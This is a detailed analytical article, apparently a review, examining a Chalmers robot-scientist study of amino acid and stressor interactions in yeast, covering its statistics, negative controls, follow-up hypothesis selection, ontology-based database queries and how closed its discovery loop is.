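Each regression tests five effects, so eight experiments produce 40 tests, plus the tests for accumulation. If none of the 40 effects were real, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce two false positives on average. The article mentions no correction for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The interaction of arginine and caffeine (p < 0.001) meets that threshold, but the interaction of glutamine and acetic acid (reported at p < 0.05) does not. The latter would fail even if the correction covered only the eight interactions between a supplement and a stressor. The 1,933 candidate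 hypotheses do not make the problem worse, because the system ranked them using older data and tested its choices on new data.

Using AUC creates a more subtle problem, because the regression could show an interaction even if caffeine and arginine slowed growth independently. Yeast grows more slowly once it runs out of glucose and switches to ethanol. An untreated culture may do most of its growing well before 20 hours, so a small slowdown lowers its AUC only a little. A culture in caffeine may still be growing on glucose near the end, so the same slowdown lowers its AUC by a larger proportion.

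A simple logistic growth curve, which leaves out the later growth on ethanol, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a culture starts at 1 percent of its maximum density and has an initial growth rate of 0.4 per hour. Lowering the rate by 35 percent reduces the 20-hour AUC by 54 percent, about as much as caffeine did. Lowering it by 10 percent reduces the AUC by 14 percent, slightly more than 5 mM arginine did. With both slowdowns, the AUC is 36 percent of the untreated value, but multiplying the separate effects predicts 40 percent, which produces a false interaction of about −9 percent. Other starting densities would give other figures, but the effect seems unlikely to explain the −65 percent for arginine and caffeine. It could matter for weaker interactions. The team has published its data, so other researchers could check by comparing growth rates instead of AUCs.

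Significant interactions are also common in yeast. *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection* describes a similar linear model of log-transformed growth for combinations of carbon and nitrogen sources. With 701 replicates of ordinary yeast, all but three of the model's terms were significant at p < 0.01. With enough replicates, even a tiny interaction becomes significant, so a biologist learns more from the size of an effect than from its p-value.

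The same result is a reason not to generalize too far from the Chalmers experiments. If the effect of one nutrient often depends on the others, arginine may affect caffeine resistance differently in a richer medium. The Chalmers finding applies to one strain, in a medium with glucose and ammonium, at one dose of caffeine. Using a single strain and medium makes the comparison between wells cleaner, but leaves unknown how widely the effect holds.

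### Does TORC1 explain the result?

Because the wells differed only in what the robots added, the experiment supports the claim that adding arginine made caffeine more harmful to this yeast, but it doesn't show how. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the two compounds probably interact through TORC1, which Queen Mary University of London's *New drug and enzyme class found to have anti-ageing properties* describes as the "growth-promoting arm" of a pathway called TOR. They cite caffeine's inhibition of TORC1 and earlier research that links arginine closely to TORC1 activity.

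This explanation is plausible, but it does not readily explain the direction of the effect. Amino acids generally stimulate TORC1. If arginine did so here, it should partly offset the caffeine and help the yeast grow, but the opposite happened in the experiment. For the explanation to work, extra arginine would have to lower TORC1 activity or make the cell more dependent on it.

The Queen Mary researchers found that agmatinases, enzymes that convert agmatine into polyamines, are part of a feedback loop that restrains TOR. Many organisms make agmatine from arginine, so extra arginine might strengthen this restraint. This is speculation, since the Chalmers experiment did not test this route.

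The two parts of the explanation need different tests. The robots could test whether arginine has to enter the cell by repeating the experiment with a strain that lacks Can1, the main arginine transporter. If the effect depends on accumulation, it should shrink in that strain. They could test the role of TORC1 with a mutant whose TORC1 resists caffeine. Arginine should then make much less difference to growth in caffeine, unless caffeine also harms the cells in some other way that arginine affects.

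## What did the first seven experiments find?

Of the first seven hypotheses, only the one about arginine and caffeine passed all three checks: the effect went in the predicted direction, the amino acid accumulated inside the cells, and the negative control had a weaker effect.

The system chose the seven hypotheses by weight. Two involve arginine, two involve glutamate, and glutamine, lysine and proline have one each. Each hypothesis pairs an amino acid with a stressor, which Brunnsåker and colleagues describe as the most common type of hypothesis the system generated.

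| Hypothesis | Predicted effect of adding the amino acid on resistance | Observed effect | Did the amino acid accumulate? | Was the effect specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Less arginine, more caffeine resistance | Lower | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| 2. More glutamate, less spermine resistance | Lower | Lower | No clear change | Yes |
| 3. More glutamate, less formic acid resistance | Lower | Higher | No clear change | No |
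| 4. Less glutamine, less acetic acid resistance | Higher | Lower | No clear change | No |
| 5. More lysine, less resistance to 30% sucrose | Lower | Higher | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Less arginine, less lithium resistance | Higher | No clear effect | Yes | No |
| 7. More proline, more lactic acid resistance | Higher | No clear effect | Yes | No |

Two of the seven experiments showed a specific effect in the predicted direction, three showed an effect in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear effect.

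Two rows of this table differ from the journal article's table because that table contradicts the article's text. For glutamate and formic acid, the article's table has a plus sign for the predicted effect and a minus sign for the observed one. The signs are probably swapped, since the hypothesis predicts a decrease and Brunnsåker and colleagues report an increase in the text. For glutamine and acetic acid, the article's table shows that glutamine accumulated, but they write in the text that the change was not significant. Neither error changes the tally, because both effects went against the prediction either way.

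Of the five clear effects, the system predicted the direction of two. Coin flips would get two or three right on average, so these results provide no evidence that the system can predict the direction of an effect. Five results are also too few to show that its predictions are useless, because a method that was right 70 percent of the time would get two or fewer right in about one case in six. All three predictions that an amino acid would protect the yeast failed.

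The assumption of linearity does not obviously explain the failures. In three experiments, the laboratory added an amino acid to test a hypothesis about having less of it, and one of the three predictions was right. The other four experiments tested hypotheses about having more of an amino acid, and one of those predictions was also right.

### Glutamate and spermine

Spermine, a polyamine, is a small, positively charged molecule that yeast makes but that is toxic in large amounts. Glutamate alone raised growth slightly, but not significantly. In yeast treated with 1 mM spermine, glutamate had an interaction effect of −4.6 percent per mM (p < 0.01). If this compounds, as in the caffeine experiment, the effect at 10 mM is 0.954¹⁰ − 1 = −38 percent. The same dose of alanine had the opposite effect, +45.5 percent (p < 0.05).

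The amount of glutamate inside the cells did not increase, so the researchers call the hypothesis only "partially consistent" with the data. They suggest that the cells converted the glutamate into another metabolite, which then made spermine more harmful. This is plausible, because yeast uses glutamate to supply nitrogen for most of its other amino acids. But glutamate could also have accumulated early and disappeared before the measurement at 20 hours, or it could have changed how much spermine entered the cells.

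The last possibility has some support. According to *Agp2, a Member of the Yeast Amino Acid Permease Family, Positively Regulates*, yeast takes up spermine and related compounds mainly through two transporters, Dur3 and Sam3, and Sam3 belongs to a family that also includes amino acid transporters. Agp2 promotes this uptake, possibly by sensing nutrients and controlling the transporters' genes. If glutamate affected any of these proteins, it could increase spermine uptake even if glutamate itself did not build up in the cell. Measuring spermine in cells with and without added glutamate would test this.

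The alanine wells provide some unplanned support for the hypothesis. Alanine significantly lowered the amount of glutamate inside the cells (p < 0.001) and made the yeast more resistant to spermine, as expected if glutamate reduces resistance. This evidence is weak, since alanine probably changed many other metabolites too.

### Glutamate and formic acid

Glutamate made formic acid less harmful, by 9.5 percent per mM (p < 0.001), although the system had predicted the opposite. At 10 mM, that would multiply growth in the acid by about 2.5. The control, which the system had chosen because it predicted it would have no effect, multiplied growth by 5.9 (+486 percent, p < 0.001), almost cancelling the effect of the acid. This was the largest interaction in the first seven experiments.

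Here it matters whether the control was alanine, as in the article, or arginine, as on most of the labels in the thesis's chart. Formic acid enters cells mainly in its uncharged form, and the share in that form depends on the acidity of the medium:

uncharged share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − 3.75)).

Half of the formic acid is uncharged at pH 3.75, but only 9 percent is at pH 4.75. Arginine is a base, so unless the laboratory neutralized it first, 10 mM arginine could neutralize most of the 10 mM formic acid. The yeast would then grow well simply because little of the acid could enter the cells. Alanine barely affects the pH, so if the control was alanine, the rescue needs a biological explanation and is worth following up.

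Part of glutamate's effect could also be simple chemistry, because laboratories often use glutamate as a sodium salt, which would take up some of the acid. Measuring the pH of each mixture would show whether this happened.

### Glutamine and acetic acid

The system predicted that glutamine would protect yeast from acetic acid, but glutamine made the acid more harmful, by 4.3 percent per mM (p < 0.05), or about 36 percent at 10 mM. Leucine, the control, had almost the same effect at 10 mM (−36.9 percent, p < 0.01), so the experiment gives no reason to think that glutamine has a special role. The researchers saw no clear accumulation, so they again suggested that a downstream metabolite was involved.

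The prediction was reasonable given earlier research. A review, *Response mechanisms of Saccharomyces cerevisiae to the stress factors present in lignocellulose*, describes an experiment in which cysteine, glycine and glutamate, each at 20 mg per litre, slightly increased resistance to acetic acid. Glutamate is one chemical step away from glutamine. However, the glutamate dose was only about 0.14 mM. The highest glutamine dose in the Chalmers experiment was probably about 70 times higher, at 10 mM to match the leucine.

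A low dose of glutamine might help while a high dose does harm. The Chalmers analysis could easily miss this, because its regression fits a single straight line to the effects of both doses. The low-dose wells would show whether the effect changed direction.

### Lysine and sucrose

A medium with 30 percent sucrose contains 300 grams of sugar per litre, which draws water out of the cells. The system predicted that lysine would make this osmotic stress worse, but lysine protected the yeast, with an interaction effect of +8.9 percent per mM (p < 0.001). At 10 mM, that would multiply growth under stress by about 2.3. Valine, the control, also helped, but only by 22.5 percent at 10 mM (p < 0.05). Lysine inside the cells increased at the highest dose (p < 0.05).

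Apart from the wrong prediction, this experiment went as well as the caffeine experiment. The effect was large, lysine got into the cells, and valine's effect was only about a quarter as strong on the log scale. Extra nitrogen is also an unlikely explanation, because baker's yeast cannot live on lysine as its only nitrogen source, and the medium already contained plenty of ammonium.

The correlation behind this prediction may be real but misleading. Deletion strains that cope badly with sucrose might contain more lysine because they are compensating for some underlying defect. The regression would then link lysine to sensitivity even though lysine protects the cells. Nobody has tested this explanation.

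### Two predictions of protection that failed

Lithium chloride at 100 mM cut growth by 84.6 percent (p < 0.001), which left plenty of room for improvement. The system predicted that arginine would help, but it made little difference. Arginine did accumulate inside the cells at the higher dose (p < 0.05), so the failure points to the second step of the hypothesis, that accumulation leads to resistance. This makes the result more informative than the glutamine failure.

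Alanine again had unexpected effects, lowering the amount of arginine in the cells (p < 0.05) and making lithium more harmful, by 15.9 percent at 5 mM (p < 0.05). The alanine wells fit the original hypothesis that less arginine means less resistance to lithium. Perhaps yeast in lithium needs a normal amount of arginine but gains nothing from more. However, the arginine measurements come from wells without lithium, and alanine could have worsened the stress in some other way. Lowering arginine directly, for example with a strain that makes less of it, would be a better test.

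In the experiment with proline and lactic acid, proline had a minimal effect on resistance, although the article's table shows that it accumulated. Proline and alanine both had moderate effects on growth, but only alanine's was significant (−38.6 percent at 20 mM, p < 0.001). The text is unclear about whether this figure is alanine's effect on growth alone or its interaction with lactic acid.

Across the seven experiments, arginine, lysine and proline built up inside the cells, while glutamate and glutamine did not clearly do so. Yeast constantly makes glutamate and glutamine from ammonium and uses them to build other molecules, whereas it can store large amounts of arginine and lysine in the vacuole. A future version of the system could use this pattern when choosing what to add. For example, if a hypothesis concerns glutamate, changing the activity of an enzyme that makes or consumes it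 may work better than adding it to the medium.

### How did the negative controls behave?

The table below compares each supplement with its control at the same concentration. The percentages for the supplements are calculated by compounding the published effects per mM. For glutamine and lysine, the calculation assumes that the highest dose matched the control's.

| Stressor | Interaction effect of the supplement | Interaction effect of the negative control |
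|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Arginine, 5 mM: −65% | Alanine: −31.6% |
| Spermine | Glutamate, 10 mM: −38% | Alanine: +45.5% |
| Formic acid | Glutamate, 10 mM: +148% | Alanine: +486% |
| Acetic acid | Glutamine, 10 mM: −36% | Leucine: −36.9% |
| Sucrose | Lysine, 10 mM: +135% | Valine: +22.5% |
| Lithium | Arginine, 5 mM: little effect | Alanine: −15.9% |
| Lactic acid | Proline, 20 mM: minimal effect | Alanine: −38.6% (possibly on growth alone) |

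All seven controls had a significant effect of some kind, and at least six had a significant interaction with the stressor. If those six were inert, the chance of all of them reaching p < 0.05 would be 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million.

The controls did more than feed the yeast. Alanine made yeast more sensitive to caffeine and lithium but more resistant to spermine and, if the article's label is right, formic acid. Amino acids can also be toxic. In *Growth Inhibition by Amino Acids in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Ruiz, van ’t Klooster and colleagues (2020) engineered yeast to produce extra amino acid transporters and found that amino acid concentrations of 0.5 to 5 mM could then slow growth. They concluded that every amino acid yeast uses to build proteins is harmful if enough of it enters the cell.

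Ordinary yeast usually avoids this problem. *Methionine-triggered growth arrest reveals activation of Gcn2 by methionine transporter endocytosis* reports that yeast grew normally with an excess of most amino acids, but isoleucine, phenylalanine, methionine and histidine severely slowed its growth. *Ncl1-mediated metabolic rewiring critical during metabolic stress* describes a similar screen in which several amino acids, including valine, inhibited a common laboratory strain. Only cysteine inhibited a strain that, like the one at Chalmers, can make all its own amino acids.

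Alanine, leucine and valine were therefore reasonable controls for healthy yeast, but the experiments needed controls that were inert in stressed yeast. A stressor can disrupt the cell's use of nitrogen, and many amino acids may then affect growth. For example, *Diethyl phthalate (DEP) perturbs nitrogen metabolism in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that adding amino acids could rescue yeast from diethyl phthalate, a chemical used to soften plastics.

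This weakens the conclusions about specificity. Glutamate's effect on spermine resistance counts as specific because alanine had the opposite effect, but nobody knows whether leucine or valine would have had the same effect as glutamate. With a single control, "specific" means only that the supplement had a stronger effect than one other amino acid, or an effect in a different direction.

### Are the interactions new?

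Brunnsåker and colleagues say that several of the interactions were previously unknown, and Gower lists "novel biochemical-stressor interactions" among the main results of his thesis. The article does not describe a systematic literature search, so these claims depend largely on what the researchers knew of earlier work.

The claim about glutamate and spermine looks plausible. Biologists already knew that spermine can be toxic to yeast and that the two compounds are connected in metabolism. YMDB, a database of yeast metabolites, places spermine in the pathway for glutathione, a protective molecule that cells make partly from glutamate. It also lists a reaction that breaks down spermine and produces hydrogen peroxide, which glutathione helps cells remove. This chemistry would suggest that glutamate protects yeast from spermine, so the opposite result is more surprising than the connection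 itself.

Brunnsåker and colleagues changed how they described this result. The abstract of the first preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, mentions "antagonistic effects between glutamate and spermine", but in the abstract of the retitled version they call the effect "synergistic growth inhibition". These terms normally have opposite meanings. Two harmful compounds are antagonistic if they do less harm together than expected, and synergistic if they do more. The later wording fits the published figure of −4.6 percent per mM, and the earlier wording may just have been imprecise.

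The researchers acknowledge that earlier work had reported a role for glutamate in formic acid tolerance. They do not present the control's much larger effect as a discovery, although it may be the more interesting result if the compound really was alanine.

The specific finding that lysine protects yeast against sucrose seems to be new, but similar effects were already known. Linder's *Nitrogen source-dependent inhibition of yeast growth by glycine and its N-methylated derivatives* cites earlier work in which glycine, another amino acid, improved the survival of baker's yeast in very concentrated fermentations, which also put cells under osmotic stress. Lysine has also been linked to a different type of stress. The Francis Crick Institute's *Metabolic reprogramming through lysine harvesting strengthens microbial stress defences* describes yeast that lacked Tpo1, a transporter of spermine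 and related compounds. When exposed to hydrogen peroxide, this yeast increased some of its lysine-making enzymes faster and more strongly than usual.

Brunnsåker and colleagues also cite a study in which yeast reduced the expression of lysine-related genes under high sugar, but say that direct functional links "remain sparse". If stressed cells make less lysine than they need, external lysine could help them. The Chalmers experiment makes that idea worth testing.

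### Can a wrong prediction still be a discovery?

The researchers argue that failed predictions can still reveal real interactions, and give lysine and sucrose as an example. In his thesis, Brunnsåker adds that failures produced "valuable insights", such as signs that a downstream metabolite caused an effect.

This argument is sound for individual results, because lysine's protective effect does not depend on the reasoning that led to the experiment. The statistical evidence for that effect is also at least as strong as the evidence for the interaction between glutamate and spermine, which the abstract highlights. The lysine result (p < 0.001) would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 40 regression tests, but the glutamate and spermine result (reported as p < 0.01) might not.

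The argument is a much weaker defence of the system's method for choosing experiments. If an effect in either direction counts as a success, five of the seven supplements succeeded, but so did at least six of the seven controls, which the system had picked because the regression showed no link between them and the rule in question. At equal concentrations, the supplement had the stronger effect on the log scale in three experiments, the control did in two or three, and the two were about equal in the acetic acid experiment. Seven experiments, five of them with the same control, are too few to show that the regression is useless. But on this evidence, the researchers might have found as many interactions by choosing amino acids at random.

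## How do results shape the next question?

The system ranked its 1,933 hypotheses before the robots had grown any yeast. The first seven experiments came from that ranking, so their results could not affect which of the seven came next. The results affected later work twice, once through a regression on metabolite measurements and once through a search of stored results.

### From glutamate to aminoadipate

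Glutamate had unexpectedly made formic acid less harmful without clearly building up inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues think a metabolite further down the pathway was probably responsible. Because the robots had measured growth and metabolites in every culture, the system could look for metabolites whose levels correlated with better growth.

For this it used an elastic net, the same type of regression that had produced the original hypotheses, but on different data.

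| | Original hypotheses | Follow-up hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 4,678 deletion strains | At most 40 cultures of the reference strain |
| Inputs | Rules about the strains' traits | Metabolite levels |
| What the regression predicts | The level of an amino acid | Growth in formic acid (AUC) |

The figure of 40 assumes ten wells for each of the plate's four mixtures containing formic acid. The article is inconsistent about which experiment supplied the data. The main text names the glutamate and formic acid hypothesis, while a figure caption and a table footnote give the hypothesis number for glutamine and acetic acid. The main text must be right, because only the glutamate experiment used formic acid.

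The regression ranked the metabolites by the size of their coefficients. In the chart in Brunnsåker's thesis, the list begins with ademetionine, a compound that cells use to transfer methyl groups, followed by aminoadipate and valine. The system took the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock, which was aminoadipate. A script then wrote a rule in the usual format, here in simplified notation:

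`+aminoadipate, cells(A) ← phenotype(A, increased resistance, B, C), compound(B, formic acid), condition(C, 10 mM formic acid)`

The script took the stressor and its dose from the records of the earlier experiment. The hypothesis then went through the same planning, laboratory work and statistics as the others.

This is a better way to choose an experiment than the original regression in one important respect. The correlation comes from the same strain, medium and stressor as the experiment that tests it, so a missing gene can't produce a misleading link. The choice also makes biochemical sense. Yeast makes aminoadipate on the way to lysine, using an amino group from glutamate, so extra glutamate could plausibly affect it. (By coincidence, the enzyme for this step is the one whose genes the group's first robot scientist, Adam, helped to identify.)

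The regression had a cross-validated R² of 0.48, so metabolite levels explained about half of the variation in growth among cultures left out of the fitting. This is respectable for noisy data, but it may be easier to achieve than it looks. There were four groups of cultures, given no supplement, a little glutamate, a lot of glutamate or the negative control, and the control group had by far the largest gain in resistance. Judging by the published interaction effects alone, a model that only separated the control group from the rest would explain about 90 percent of the variation between the four group averages. A metabolite could therefore rank highly just because the control amino acid changed its level, even if the metabolite had no effect on resistance.

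The thesis's chart contains a hint of this. Its top ten metabolites include arginine and two compounds that yeast uses to make it, citrulline and acetylornithine. This would be expected if the negative control, which the thesis and the article label differently, was arginine rather than alanine. Leaving out one group at a time during cross-validation would be a harder and more informative test of the regression.

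### Did aminoadipate protect the yeast?

In the follow-up experiment, aminoadipate and formic acid had an interaction effect of +7 percent per mM (p < 0.05). If the effect compounds, as in the caffeine experiment, it reaches 1.07⁵ − 1 = +40 percent at 5 mM. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the result a partial rescue and the first demonstration that aminoadipate gives yeast resistance to formic acid.

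"Rescue" may be too strong, because both compounds are highly toxic on their own. A positive interaction means only that together they do less harm than their separate effects predict. For aminoadipate to improve growth in formic acid, the 40 percent gain has to outweigh its own toxicity. The break-even point is

1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71.

If 5 mM aminoadipate alone cuts growth by more than 29 percent, yeast grows less with both compounds than with formic acid alone. Adding aminoadipate would then not help a farmer or brewer whose tank contains formic acid.

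The researchers also warn that saturation effects can produce a positive interaction without any protection. In an invented example, formic acid alone leaves 15 percent of the untreated AUC and aminoadipate alone leaves 30 percent, so multiplying the two predicts 4.5 percent for the combination. But a culture that never grows still has an AUC above zero, because the starting cells scatter some light. If that minimum is 5 percent, the yeast seems to do 11 percent better than predicted even though it has not grown at all. Repeating the experiment with lower doses of both compounds would show whether the effect is real.

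The article's table also shows a mismatch in accumulation, with a plus sign for the predicted change in aminoadipate inside the cells and a minus sign for the observed one. If the minus sign is correct, adding aminoadipate to the medium lowered the amount inside the cells. This could happen if the cells turned the added aminoadipate into lysine, which inhibits the start of the pathway, and so made less aminoadipate themselves. But the hypothesis would still have failed at its first step, which was that the supplement would make aminoadipate accumulate in the cells. The researchers describe this hypothesis as confirmed, although they called the glutamate and spermine hypothesis only "partially consistent" with the data because glutamate had not accumulated.

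The minus sign may be a mistake. Two other rows of the table conflict with the text, and the researchers leave aminoadipate out of their list of hypotheses in which the supplement failed to accumulate.

The experiment provides some evidence that aminoadipate and formic acid interact in the predicted direction. The evidence is weaker than for arginine and caffeine, since p < 0.05 would not survive a correction for the study's 40 regression tests. One successful follow-up can't show that this way of choosing experiments works better than chance. To find out, the team could follow up several experiments, each time testing the top-ranked metabolite alongside one picked at random.

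### How does the database store a hypothesis?

The other way earlier results inform new decisions is through a search of the graph database. A program can match a hypothesis with an earlier experiment only if both use the same terms, so the researchers needed a formal way to write down hypotheses.

They started from the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology (APO), the vocabulary that yeast databases use for traits. (Ascomycetes are the group of fungi that includes baker's yeast.) An APO record has four parts: the type of mutant, the trait, a qualifier such as "increased", and the type of experiment. The qualifier always compares a mutant with ordinary yeast. This works for a record such as "this deletion strain has increased resistance to caffeine", but not for the claim that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better, whatever caused the shortage.

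The researchers therefore added the idea of an organism state, which is a collection of changes in an organism's genes or traits. They also added relations between states and links from traits to the chemicals in ChEBI. A hypothesis then takes the form "state A implies state B". The arginine and caffeine hypothesis might look like this, with simplified notation and invented names:

LowArginine ⊑ OrganismState ⊓ ∃hasTrait.(DecreasedAccumulation ⊓ ∃concerns.Arginine)

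CaffeineResistant ⊑ OrganismState ⊓ ∃hasTrait.(IncreasedResistance ⊓ ∃concerns.Caffeine)

LowArginine ⊑ ∃implies.CaffeineResistant

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has at least one". So the first line describes LowArginine as an organism state with at least one trait that is a decreased accumulation and concerns arginine. The last line links the two states.

This notation is description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes and the relations between them. The system stores the definitions in OWL-DL, a standard computer-readable version. OWL-DL restricts what people can express so that a program checking the definitions for contradictions is guaranteed to finish. The restriction matters little here, and the format can represent states that combine several genes or stressors.

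The relation "implies" records what a hypothesis claims, but the database does not work out whether the claim is true. Statistical analysis is still needed for that. Plans and results go into the same database, using terms from two further ontologies, one for biomedical investigations in general and one for the group's own laboratory data.

The underlying database system is older than the AI scientist. Reder, Gower and colleagues (2023) designed it for laboratories where software does most of the reading and writing. They explain in *Genesis-DB* that the robots Adam and Eve had relied on internal copies of public databases because a small change in the original could break the robots' software. Ontologies reduce this risk because their maintainers normally mark outdated terms as obsolete instead of deleting them.

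The extension to APO is a practical tool, and Brunnsåker and colleagues did not formally evaluate how much it can express. Adding a new form of hypothesis or experiment also takes programming, because someone has to write new queries and new files that translate the data into the ontologies' terms.

### Testing a hypothesis without an experiment

The researchers demonstrated the search with a hypothesis about proline. In the original data, deletion strains with decreased resistance to formic acid tended to contain more proline, so the system predicted that extra proline would make the acid more harmful. Before planning an experiment, it sent the database a question in SPARQL, a query language for linked data. A simplified version, again with invented names, might be:

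```
ASK {
  ?experiment  supplement  proline .
  ?experiment  stressor    formic_acid .
}
```

The question mark means `?experiment` can stand for any experiment that meets both conditions. An ASK query returns only yes or no. If the answer is no, the hypothesis goes to GPT-4o for planning as usual. If it is yes, a SELECT query retrieves the measurements.

Existing data could test this hypothesis because proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment. That plate included yeast with proline, with formic acid, with both and with neither. The data showed no loss of resistance, which is inconsistent with the prediction. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that the system can give the hypothesis a low priority and save the cost of a new plate.

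Lowering the hypothesis's priority is more sensible than rejecting it, because the borrowed data are weaker than data from a planned experiment would be. They cover only one dose of proline, 5 mM. The article's table also lists the change in proline inside the cells as inconclusive, so the cells may never have reached the state the hypothesis is about. Proline did accumulate in the lactic acid experiment, where the control's dose was 20 mM, so a higher dose might give a different result for formic acid. The borrowed data also lack a negative control chosen for this hypothesis.

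So far, most searches of the database would find nothing. Each plate tests two compounds against one stressor, so the eight plates cover 16 combinations, compared with 1,933 hypotheses. The savings should grow as the laboratory runs more plates, and they require almost no extra work, because every experiment needs a negative control anyway.

A query can also reveal what nobody has tested. In a demonstration of Genesis-DB, Reder, Gower and their colleagues used published data from yeast grown at 30 °C to build a network of which genes regulate which. A query showed that the database held no heat stress experiments, although some genes in the network were known to respond to heat. They then added data from the same study at 36 °C, as if a robot had just run the experiment, and rebuilt the network. People ran the scripts by hand, so the demonstration only simulated a loop. The Chalmers system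 could use similar queries to find gaps in its own data.

Using old results both to suggest hypotheses and to test them risks testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. The data from the glutamate experiment suggested the aminoadipate hypothesis and could not fairly test it, so the team grew new cultures. The proline hypothesis came from the deletion strains, so the stored results were a fair test. With thousands of hypotheses, the system would need to track which data had suggested each one and exclude those data from its searches.

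### How closed is the loop?

The aminoadipate experiment meets the basic definition of a closed loop, since the results of one experiment determined what the robots added in the next. But it was only one of eight experiments. The aminoadipate plate produced the same kind of data as the glutamate plate, so the system could have used it to choose another metabolite, but the published work doesn't include that second step.

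Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the paper's authors, says in Wik's article for the university that the AI scientist could "iteratively refine its understanding based on new evidence". This seems to conflict with Brunnsåker's acknowledgement that the system does not update its own models. He adds in his thesis that truly closed-loop discovery would require it to learn much more from failure. The thesis dates from 2025, but the journal article describes the same single refinement.

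These statements are compatible only if the system's "understanding" means the contents of its database, which grow with each experiment. The logical rules and regression coefficients behind the original hypotheses stayed the same throughout. Lysine protected yeast against sucrose, contrary to the prediction, but this result did not change the weight of any other hypothesis about lysine or sucrose. A biologist would probably have become more doubtful about at least some of them.

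It is also unclear how much of the decision to follow up was automatic. The standard analysis ranks metabolites by their link to growth, so any of the first seven experiments could have led to a follow-up. The article gives no rule for choosing the formic acid experiment over the others, so a person may have chosen it. It also gives no rule for deciding when to stop.

In *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2024), Gower, Korovin and colleagues describe a robot scientist as a system that carries out every activity of scientific enquiry and joins them together without human intervention. In his thesis, Gower divides research into a cycle of eight steps, from a theory to a statistical test that suggests changes to it. He credits the Chalmers study with a new contribution to every step. This is a reasonable description of the individual steps, but a closed loop must also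 connect the last step back to the first. The Chalmers system makes this connection for one metabolite and leaves the original model unchanged.

### What would learning from failure involve?

Refitting the regression with each new result added is the obvious improvement, but it is difficult because the old table describes deletion strains and the new results all come from the reference strain. The system would need a model that covers both kinds of data, or a second model that learns when the first is reliable.

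The system would also have to decide whether a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis or against another assumption. An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, a point philosophers of science call the Duhem thesis. When glutamine failed to protect yeast from acetic acid, the original correlation could have been misleading, the glutamine might not have accumulated, or the effect might not be linear. Metabolite measurements help narrow down the cause. In the lithium experiment, for example, arginine did accumulate, so the system should keep that assumption and lower its confidence in the link between arginine and lithium resistance.

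A simple start would be to keep a record of how often the predictions are right. Suppose the system initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After r correct predictions out of n, its estimate of the chance that the next one is right is

(r + 1) / (n + 2).

The system correctly predicted the direction of two of the five clear effects in the first seven experiments. The estimate would fall from 50 percent to 3/7, or about 43 percent. With more data, the system could keep separate records for each amino acid or type of stressor and learn which of its predictions are more reliable.

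The system currently lacks an explicit measure of uncertainty. It calculates the weight of each original hypothesis from the average of ten fitted coefficients, which does not show how much the ten fits disagree. A coefficient of 0.5 in all ten fits would receive the same weight as a coefficient of 5 in one fit and zero in the other nine, although the first pattern is much more convincing. Keeping the spread as well as the average would be an easy improvement, but it would still not show whether a correlation is causal.

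Uncertainty also matters for choosing experiments. Gower and colleagues argue that scientific discovery resembles active learning, a form of machine learning in which the program chooses which example to learn from next. It usually picks a case its model is very uncertain about, or one unlike those it has already seen. They prefer active learning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Experiments are too slow and expensive for the many trials reinforcement learning needs, and it is hard to define a single reward for good science.

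The Chalmers system favours the hypotheses with the highest weights, where the model indicates the strongest links. This is close to the opposite of active learning. It is a reasonable way to look for large effects in a handful of experiments, but it is poorly suited to finding where the model is wrong.

### Which experiment is worth running?

At 20 hours per plate, testing all 1,933 hypotheses one after another would take about 4.4 years, not counting preparation or repeats. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that a larger version of the system will need strict selection to get the most information from each run. Brunnsåker's thesis sketches how this selection might work.

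The starting point is that a surprising result carries more information than an expected one. If an outcome x has probability p(x), its information content is

I(x) = −log₂ p(x).

The unit is the bit. An outcome with a probability of 50 percent carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 10 percent carries about 3.3 bits. (The thesis allows any base for the logarithm, and base 2 gives bits.) Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the system would use the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

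I(e) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where e is the experiment. The cost is a weighted sum of money, time and other resources:

C(e) = x₁ × money + x₂ × time + x₃ × resources + …

The weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ convert everything into a common unit. The system would then choose the experiment with the highest value of I(e) / C(e). The table below applies this rule to four invented experiments, with the cost of an ordinary plate set to 1.

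| Option | Probabilities of the outcomes | Expected information | Cost | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plate for a doubtful hypothesis | 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 1 | 1.00 |
| A plate for a hypothesis that is almost certainly true | 90%, 10% | 0.47 bits | 1 | 0.47 |
| A larger experiment with three equally likely outcomes | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 bits | 4 | 0.40 |
| A search of existing data | 90%, 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.01 | 47 |

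The doubtful hypothesis is worth twice as much as the nearly certain one, even though it is more likely to fail. The larger experiment provides the most information but is the worst value. Searching existing data costs so little that it is by far the best value, which supports the researchers' decision to query the database before planning an experiment.

The formula has a weakness, because it treats an outcome that is unpredictable due to noise as informative. If a faulty plate reader gave random results, every outcome would be a coin flip worth 1 bit, but nobody would learn anything about yeast. A better measure subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the truth were known:

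information about the hypothesis = H(outcome) − H(outcome | truth).

Here H is the average information, calculated as above. Suppose that a hypothesis has a 50 percent chance of being true and that the experiment gives the correct verdict 80 percent of the time. The outcome contains 1 bit on average, but 0.72 bits of that come from noise, leaving 0.28 bits about the hypothesis. The faulty plate reader would score zero. This version would also favour better experiments, such as those with more replicates or more suitable doses.

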